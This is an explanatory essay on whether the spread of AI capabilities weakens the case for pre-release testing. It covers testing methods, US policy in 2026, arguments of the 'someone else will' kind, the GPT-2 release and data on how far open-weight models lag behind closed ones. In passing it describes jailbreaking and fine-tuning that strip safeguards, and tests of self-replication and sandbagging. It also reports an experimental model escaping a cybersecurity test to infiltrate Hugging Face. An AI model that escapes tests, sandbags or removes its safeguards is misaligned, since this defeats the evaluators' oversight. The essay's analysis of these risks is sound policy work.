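# Does the spread of AI capabilities undermine the case for testing models before release?

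## What is pre-release testing, and how do AI capabilities spread?

Pre-release testing means checking an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and bad behaviour before anyone outside the company that built it can use it. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Their developers test them, and so do government bodies in Britain and the United States. They do so because the abilities that help a chemist or a software engineer can also help someone make a poison or break into a hospital's computers.

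Some people doubt that pre-release testing achieves much. They argue that whatever one developer does, others will soon reach the same capability, and some of them will make it available to everyone. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how the tests work and how capabilities spread from one developer to everyone else.

### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs very large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the output is useful. Training is expensive, but copying the finished weights is not. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

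A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers reach it only through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", which slightly overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

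Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model. Some are built into the weights, as when developers train a model to refuse certain requests. Others, such as monitoring conversations or controlling who may have an account, are part of the service the developer runs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets only the refusals, and can bypass or remove those. They can jailbreak the model, which means wording a request so that the model answers despite its training. They can also fine-tune it, which means briefly training it further on new data. Özcan and colleagues describe fine-tuning as needing minimal cost and effort. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless. Licence terms do not help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

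If the developer of a closed model finds a flaw after release, it can at least partly fix the problem by patching the model, cutting off a customer or withdrawing the service. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that other people have already downloaded. A pre-release test of an open-weight model therefore comes before the developer's last real decision about the model, which is whether to release it.

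### What happens in a test

Much of what the public knows about the methods comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has evaluated frontier models since November 2023. The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems.

Testing usually starts by measuring what a model can do. Evaluators give it questions that a computer can mark, or hacking puzzles in which it must find a hidden piece of text. Harder tests require longer work, such as a complete laboratory protocol or an attack on a simulated computer network. Scores are hard to interpret without a comparison, so the institute also gives its questions to people. On its biology questions, experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%, and models overtook them in early 2024.

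A model that can answer hard questions about viruses may not help anyone grow one, so evaluators also run uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can do without it. In one, a group of non-experts used frontier models to write a protocol for viral recovery (producing live virus in a laboratory), while another group had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the first group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. That is a large effect, but the study tested writing a protocol, and carrying one out takes other skills.

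Capability tests can also underestimate what a model can do. If a model refuses a dangerous request, testers don't learn whether it could have fulfilled it. For this reason, developers often give American government evaluators versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Test results also depend on the software around the model. Engineers build "scaffolds" that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and in late 2024 the best of these raised average success on a set of software engineering problems by almost 40%. A tester with a poor scaffold will miss what a determined user could get out of the same model. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper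 limit of what models can do.

Evaluators also try to get past the model's safeguards. The British testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, but the effort required varied enormously. For certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months apart. A safeguard test is therefore best read as an estimate of how much effort an attacker would need. Many casual misusers will give up at a level of difficulty that would not stop a well-funded group.

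Evaluators also study what a model might do without a malicious user, by looking for the skills it would need to escape human control. Success rates on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models could sometimes "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, when testers prompted them to. The institute had seen no evidence of models attempting either spontaneously, but its findings only cover models released up to October 2025. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Some dangers evidently arise while a model is still inside the developer, before any decision about releasing it.

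Based on the test results, the developer can release the model to everyone, restrict it (for example, to vetted customers or with closer monitoring), or withhold it. If the model is closed, the developer can loosen the restrictions later as it learns more. Developers mostly can't restrict an open-weight model, and the relevant test is of the model with its refusals removed, because a hostile user would run that version.

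### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models, largely to standards they set themselves. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some companies had robust protocols while others had no structured safety framework, and that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework. One company can judge a model too dangerous for open release while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation, which could be a starting point for arguing that testing is futile.

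Independent organisations also do some of the testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, based on how long a human expert would need to do them. The British institute uses METR's method for its hacking tests.

The US government body that tests AI models began under President Biden and was known for most of 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, reached testing agreements with it in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allowed for testing in classified settings.

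By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials said that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political pressure will alter or mute the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Outsiders can no longer read its results, so they cannot check whether a test changed anything about a release.

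### The US executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence. It directs agencies to protect government systems and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

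The part on testing gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The 30-day period comes before release to "other trusted partners", a select group that gets the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, though news reports have often placed it before public release. The government therefore gets access first, followed by these partners and then the public. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence. The threshold for coverage is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous in biology could still fall outside it.

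The government then went beyond the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market. Officials worked with the company on security before the models became available again, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It had planned an open launch and said publicly that it had changed the plan at the government's request. The general release came on 9 July, after a delay of 13 days.

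The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from this sequence that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and its case rests partly on an inference that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's statement confirms the request but not the motive. Still, the episode shows that the American government can hold up the release of a closed model when it wants to.

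The grounds on which it may do so are much harder to find out. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials finalised the framework in August and shared it with companies but not with the public. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was not known which models the framework covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that the GPT-5.6 case left undefined when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension and what happens when they run out.

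At the end of September the White House added a pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, and independent audits. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but no means of enforcing it has been announced, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

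### Five routes by which capabilities spread

All of these arrangements depend on the company still controlling its model. A capability can reach other people in at least five ways, and the developer has much more control over some of these ways than others.

- Independent rediscovery: another developer trains its own model and arrives at the same capability. In early 2025 OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models; American developers pulled ahead within months, and an update from DeepSeek soon brought it back into close range.
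- Open release: a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, and from then on anyone with suitable hardware can run it. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.
- Distillation: a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which costs less than reaching the same level independently. Access to the stronger model's public service can be enough to collect those outputs.
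- Theft of weights: an intruder or an employee copies the files of a closed model. The thief then has what the downloader of an open-weight model has, with no monitoring and with refusals that further training can remove.
- Misuse of a public service: the weights stay where they are, but a user jailbreaks the model or lies about the purpose of a request, and gets the dangerous help that way.

A developer that finds a danger when testing its model can decline to publish the weights, guard them better and strengthen the safeguards on its service. It can also make distillation harder by limiting who has access, but it cannot stop a competitor from developing the same capability. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Hall interviewed, doubts for roughly this reason that American restrictions could keep capable models from spreading. He thinks that once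 such models are freely available, holding back American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. Stoica was talking about restricting access rather than testing, but testing is useful in good part because the developer might restrict or withhold the model as a result. His argument therefore raises the question of what testing a model achieves if others will soon have the same capability anyway.

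## What does "spread is inevitable" claim, and how is it used against testing?

Many others share Stoica's view. At the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, people from the industry often suggested that nobody could stop the technology. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes the line "The AI genie is already out of the bottle" from the hearings. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, mentioned the experts who wanted a pause in AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on safeguards, gave his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* the subtitle "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable".

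People tend not to spell out the inference from "it will spread" to "so there is no point in testing". Some accept that capabilities will spread but reject that conclusion. Casper, for example, spends most of his talk on how to test open-weight models and make them safer. Whether the inference holds depends on what "inevitable" means, and people use the word for quite different claims.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

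Someone who calls the spread of a capability inevitable may mean any of these:

- It will spread eventually.
- It will spread within months.
- It will spread whatever any one developer does.
- It will spread whatever all developers and governments do.

Suppose only one company has a model that can break into a water utility's control systems without human help. Computing gets cheaper, so perhaps a university laboratory could train a similar model fifteen years from now. In that case the capability would spread eventually, but not within months, and utilities would have fifteen years to replace their equipment.

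If criminals instead had the capability after four months because the company published the weights, the spread would be fast, but the company would have caused it and could have prevented it. Something similar happened in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. The company first offered the model through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

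If the company guards its weights well but three rivals are about to reach the same capability independently, the capability will spread whatever the company does. But if all four companies depend on the same few suppliers of advanced chips, governments acting together might still confine it to a handful of firms. Spread would be beyond everyone's control only in a more extreme case, such as if a student could reproduce the model on a laptop using public methods.

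These claims conflate how soon the capability will spread with whose decisions could prevent it. A capability that no one can contain might still take twenty years to spread. Falling costs are good evidence for eventual spread. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) points out that by 2024 it cost around $20 to train a model in the class of GPT-2, which OpenAI had thought too risky to publish in 2019. That price is not evidence that anyone could have had such a model cheaply within months of GPT-2's announcement.

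### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case against testing goes roughly like this:

1. Others will soon have the capability, whatever this developer does.
2. Their models will not have equally good safeguards.
3. Testing helps only by keeping the capability from people who would misuse it.
4. Testing is costly.

So testing is not worth doing.

The premise that others will soon have the capability is true only if the capability spreads quickly whatever the developer does. If it spreads slowly, restricting the model could still do some good for years. The premise can be true even if governments acting together could stop the spread. Independent work by rivals supports the premise, but theft and distillation do not, because the developer can make both harder.

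Such work is often a realistic prospect. In late 2025, Casper thought open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks, though he distrusts benchmark scores. The gap on a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

The premise about safeguards concerns how other developers will behave. It can be true today simply because some of them are careless. Being confident that it will stay true requires believing something close to the strongest reading of "inevitable", that no law, agreement, example or technical advance will make the others' models safer. Current evidence supports the premise. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately altered to remove their safeguards. The best methods for hardening a finished model against such changes withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred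 at most. Developers have better prospects if they start before the model is finished. Casper describes work in which researchers removed hazardous biological material from a model's training data and made the model about ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods had. They could learn that this worked only by testing the models. Casper calls the result a proof of concept, and filtering data reliably at full scale is hard.

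The premise that rivals' models lack safeguards is also in some tension with the conclusion against testing. That lack matters only if safeguards do some good. If they do, then the time during which only well-guarded models have the capability is valuable, and developers need tests to find out whether their models are well guarded. How valuable that time is remains a separate question.

The claim that testing helps only by keeping capabilities from bad actors is the weakest of the four, and inevitable spread, in any of the four senses, would not make it truer. A developer also tests to find faults in its own product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures of kinds that existing evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. It then wrote new evaluations,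 added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, gave users more control and restored limited access. Those faults would have harmed OpenAI's users whether or not a competitor had a similar model. The episode supports supervised internal use, which is also a form of pre-release testing, more than it supports the standard tests.

Testing also warns defenders, and the warning matters more when a capability is certain to spread. If testers discover in March that a model can find flaws in hospital software, and open-weight models will have the same skill by autumn, hospitals have until autumn to fix the flaws. A developer that skips the test because "everyone will have it soon" deprives hospitals of that warning.

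Lawmakers also need to know what AI models can do before they decide whether to restrict access, fund defences or leave things alone. Testing gives them this evidence only if somebody shares the results. The American government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research, which makes the sceptics closer to right on this point, because a secret test that can only be used to delay a release helps mainly by restricting access.

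A sceptic could claim instead that testing helps *mainly* by keeping capabilities from bad actors, which is more plausible for some dangers than for others. But that claim supports only a weaker conclusion, something like "long delays after testing are often not worth it" rather than "testing is not worth doing". Many people who favour testing could agree with the weaker conclusion.

None of the four readings bears on what a test costs, but the first premise affects how people weigh that cost. Much of the expense that companies complain about comes from waiting, as in the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6, and a company minds waiting more when it is racing others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. It warns that in a future race officials might accept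 a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. Testing would put any one company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors had to run the same tests. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside evaluation at all frontier developers. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wants the government to require of everyone what Anthropic already does, which would give it an advantage. He may be right about the motive, but a shared requirement would still reduce the disadvantage of being careful.

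### "If I don't, someone else will"

The argument against testing resembles an older moral argument that politicians have often used to defend the arms trade. Tony Blair said in 2002, when he was prime minister, that Britain could close its defence industry, but the result would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* cites the remark as a typical example. James Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, calls this the inconsequence argument, which holds that the sale makes no morally relevant difference because the buyer would get the weapons elsewhere.

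The Oxford philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this way of thinking in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he does not. Glover observes that if this excuse is good, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not excuse, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer.

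Glover does not think that this settles the matter. He judges actions by their consequences, and for people who do so the excuse is hard to answer. He rejects the common retort "what if everyone did that?" because the answer depends on how one describes "that". If the description is "take the job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it", then everyone could do it and the result would be no worse. He also finds flat prohibitions unconvincing, because they would have to form a very long list with no clear principle for what goes on it. Answering the excuse requires looking more closely at what the act changes.

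Holding back a dangerous model can delay the arrival of its capabilities, because a replacement may take months to appear. "Someone else will" leaves out who will build the replacement, when, and how well. Building it also takes resources from other work. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, makes a similar point about choosing a career. He argues that comparing yourself only with the person who would take your job is too simple, because that person leaves a gap elsewhere, somebody else fills it, and so on down a chain. By the same reasoning, a rival laboratory that hurries to reproduce a dangerous model has to move staff and computers from other projects.

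Glover also imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No bandit noticeably harms any villager this time, but the villagers are just as hungry as the week before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if the fraction is too small to notice. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

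But some harms are not a matter of degree. Glover's example is an election, in which one vote either decides who wins or has no effect on who wins. AI can cause both kinds of harm. Each additional model that can write convincing fraudulent emails probably adds a little to the amount of fraud, so a developer that releases one can't say that it has contributed nothing. A complete and usable recipe for a weapon is more like the election, because once it is available to everyone, another copy may add almost nothing. The inconsequence argument can be correct in such cases. Glover adds that the reason to vote is stronger when the result of the election is less certain. Similarly, a developer is seldom certain that a rival will publish.

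What one developer does also affects what the others do. If five developers each say truthfully that another of the five would release the model anyway, each is powerless alone, but together they could prevent the release. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares competition in AI to the nuclear arms race because taking part in either may serve each party's short-term interest but leave everybody worse off. Glover thinks a principled refusal can slightly improve the moral climate of a profession. He says most scientists would attract little notice by refusing, but someone like Bertrand Russell might make an enormous difference. Frontier developers are few, and the whole industry watches them, so their position is closer to Russell's.

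*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a weakness of collective restraint called the "unilateralist's curse". If many parties can each do something alone, the least cautious one decides for all of them. An agreement among five developers is feasible, but once five hundred groups can build the model, an agreement among almost all of them may achieve little.

Glover accepts that his replies do not always succeed, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work might be justified in taking the weapons job. Christensen reaches a similar but more confident conclusion about arms sales in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), arguing that the inconsequence argument often fails on its own terms because the sales do leave the victims worse off.

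British politicians have also defended their arms sales to Saudi Arabia as possibly laudable, rather than just excusable, because it is better for the weapons to come from Britain than from another supplier. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines this defence. AI developers could similarly argue that if somebody is going to build this technology, it had better be somebody careful. A developer who argues this has a strong reason to test, because without testing it has no good grounds for calling itself the careful one. The plainer excuse, "someone else will release it", is at most a reason for releasing a model, and a developer can accept it and still find out first what the model does.

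### How the belief can bring the spread about

Some effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer of them buy it, which lowers confidence further. When a small political party does badly at one election, voting for it looks like a waste at the next.

A belief that AI capabilities will spread anyway could work the same way. A developer expects its rivals to publish, so it sees nothing to gain by withholding its own model and releases the weights. Other companies build on those weights and catch up sooner than they otherwise would have. Everyone now has better evidence that capabilities spread quickly, and the next developer finds it even harder to justify holding back.

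The belief may also stop governments from trying, because a law won't pass if enough legislators think it is impossible. Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that his industry could cause significant harm to the world. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* finds that neither was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI down, and it attributes Blumenthal's position to his belief in inevitability. But transcripts are better evidence of what senators said than of why they said it, and Blumenthal might have had ordinary political reasons to doubt that a pause could pass.

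The most familiar version is about international rivalry. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that an AI race makes precautions less likely whether the race is real or "mere narrative". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction, that Westerners promoted it far more than Chinese people did, and that some of the promoters stood to profit. It also quotes journalists who spoke privately with President Biden's senior officials and got the impression that beating China was all that mattered. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) holds that no such race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) was yet under way in mid-2025, though the rhetoric had moved in that direction and some people believed the race had started. A government that wrongly believes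 it is in a race will start racing, which gives its rival a reason to do the same.

Cheaper computing and published research would eventually have put GPT-2's abilities within everyone's reach, whatever anyone believed. Beliefs have most influence over the claims about who could prevent the spread, because these are partly predictions about what developers and governments will choose. Karpf writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", on the grounds that regulation changes what is profitable and companies pursue profit. He was responding to an essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development, and he reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, both reacted favourably to the essay. Karpf doubts that these executives will restrain themselves unless the law makes them, but they evidently do not regard the pace of AI development as fixed.

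### GPT-2, 2019

Most of these arguments came up in 2019 over GPT-2, a model that is weak by today's standards. OpenAI announced it on 14 February. GPT-2 generated text by predicting the next word, and it could write several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and some code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam.

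In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish its work. The company hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It therefore accepted that the capability would spread eventually, but thought its own release decision still made a difference.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company did in those nine months. Four outside institutions studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times.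 A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. In June OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media. It also published samples of output from all four sizes of the model, about 250,000 for each combination of size and settings, so that others could build detectors. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Much of this work was useful to people who would have to live with such models, and very little of it consisted of keeping the model from bad actors.

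Other groups soon replicated GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them, and none had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face had decided not to publish its large version, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had decided not to publish the large version of GROVER, a similar model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI concluded, "Coordination is difficult, but possible."

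Then, before OpenAI's final release in November, two master's students at Brown University published a full-sized copy, which was enough to undo the restraint of all the other groups. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before, and they put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing.

How the students worked suggests that GPT-2's spread within months depended partly on what OpenAI did. They followed OpenAI's paper and used a component that the company had released with its small models. They adapted their code from GROVER's published code, and Google supplied the computing. The capability spread fast because several organisations, including OpenAI, had published most of what a newcomer needed. A company that had announced nothing might have kept its lead for longer, but it would have warned nobody.

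Gokaslan and colleagues thought their success refuted OpenAI's strategy, which they believed relied on such models being hard to reproduce. They considered it reasonable to release their model because many others could reproduce one too, and because large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. This argument for publishing rested on inevitability, but it also included a valid point about defence. By November, Solaiman and colleagues partly agreed. They thought secrecy was no longer a workable strategy because motivated people could replicate the model.

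Other critics said GPT-2 had never been dangerous. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that some suspected a publicity stunt. The critics seem to have been right about the danger. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full model, although it admitted that it could not see everything, and it was least able to observe governments and skilled criminals. But a harmless model is a poor test of whether nine months of preparation would have helped against a harmful one.

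The people involved still disagree about what the GPT-2 decision meant. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented it as an example of "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, publicly called this false. He wrote that the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which is the approach it now says it believes in. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution.

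Jack Clark, who was also at OpenAI in 2019 and later joined Anthropic, is more critical of his own position at the time. In a retrospective that Willison quotes, he writes that forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but that he and others have been bad at predicting when, on what scale and with how much harm. He therefore urges care in giving governments new powers, since they rarely give them back. He stands by one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments measure what AI models can do and track how the technology spreads.

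## How fast have dangerous capabilities spread?

Governments and private researchers now do some of the tracking that Clark recommended. They mostly measure the lag between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its availability in an open-weight model. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about three months to about ten. The lags are this short because training keeps getting cheaper and because some of the companies that can afford it publish their weights.

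### Why the cost keeps falling

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of how spending on training becomes AI performance: p = f_a(f_h(i)). Here i is the developer's investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. A dollar buys more operations as chips improve, and the same number of operations produces higher performance as algorithms improve.

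Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. On a standard image-recognition test, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given score every nine months. Over four years, that makes a factor of 4 from hardware and about 40 from algorithms. Multiplied together, they should cut the cost of reaching the same score about 160-fold. The actual drop was slightly larger, with the cost of training a system to 93% accuracy on that test falling from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

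Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance as it gets cheaper. There is also a performance effect, in which a fixed budget buys more performance over time, so the richest developers can keep moving ahead. Suppose a capability first appears in a training run that costs $1 billion, and costs fall tenfold every two years, as the company Mosaic claimed they did for GPT-3's performance between 2020 and 2022. A company with $100 million could train such a model after two years, and a university group with $100,000 could do so after eight. By then the original developer's $1 billion would buy a training run that would have cost $10 trillion at the start.

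Dangerous capabilities should therefore usually appear first at the few developers with the largest budgets, which makes it easier to test for them. Small, specialised models may be exceptions. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. Budgets have grown enormously. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI revealed far less about GPT-4 in 2023 than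 it had about GPT-2. Both changes favour the leaders, but if performance at a task has a ceiling, the leaders eventually reach it and everyone else catches up.

For dangerous capabilities, the least realistic assumption is that people can use only models they train themselves. Under that assumption, the university group in the example waits eight years for the capability, but it would wait only two if the company with $100 million published its weights.

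### The falling cost of using a model

Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost $770 in a year and less than $5 in three. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell.

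Prices can fall much faster than average in individual cases. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the drop at roughly 725-fold, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate.

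TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) also makes clear that these are costs of using a model, not of training one. They determine how much a person with access can afford to do, but they don't give anyone the model's weights. Both o3 and Luna are closed models, so that whole fall in price happened on a service that OpenAI controls. Tabarrok argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because closed models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. That may be true of competition for ordinary customers, but a criminal who wants to avoid monitoring has a reason to use an open-weight model even if it costs more.

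### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of hacking test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a way into a website or taking a program apart to learn how it works. Eighteen need only a general technical background, and eight would usually require someone with at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months that held at every level of difficulty.

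In the other test, a model must attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

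Those figures describe the best open-weight model. AISI also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it came out. DeepSeek V4-Pro was much cheaper, though. At advertised prices, a full-length attack with it cost about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.5.

Other groups have used different methods. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's American counterpart, compares the model with earlier closed ones on hacking and general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates from an index of many benchmarks and from a separate hacking index. Lyptus Research, whose work is covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, measures the length of the hacking tasks a model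 can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the day when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. *How far behind are open models* does much the same for 17 separate benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
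| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | about 6 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
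| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Most measurements of dangerous AI skills concern hacking, which leaves an important gap in biology. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, but a single evaluation is limited evidence.

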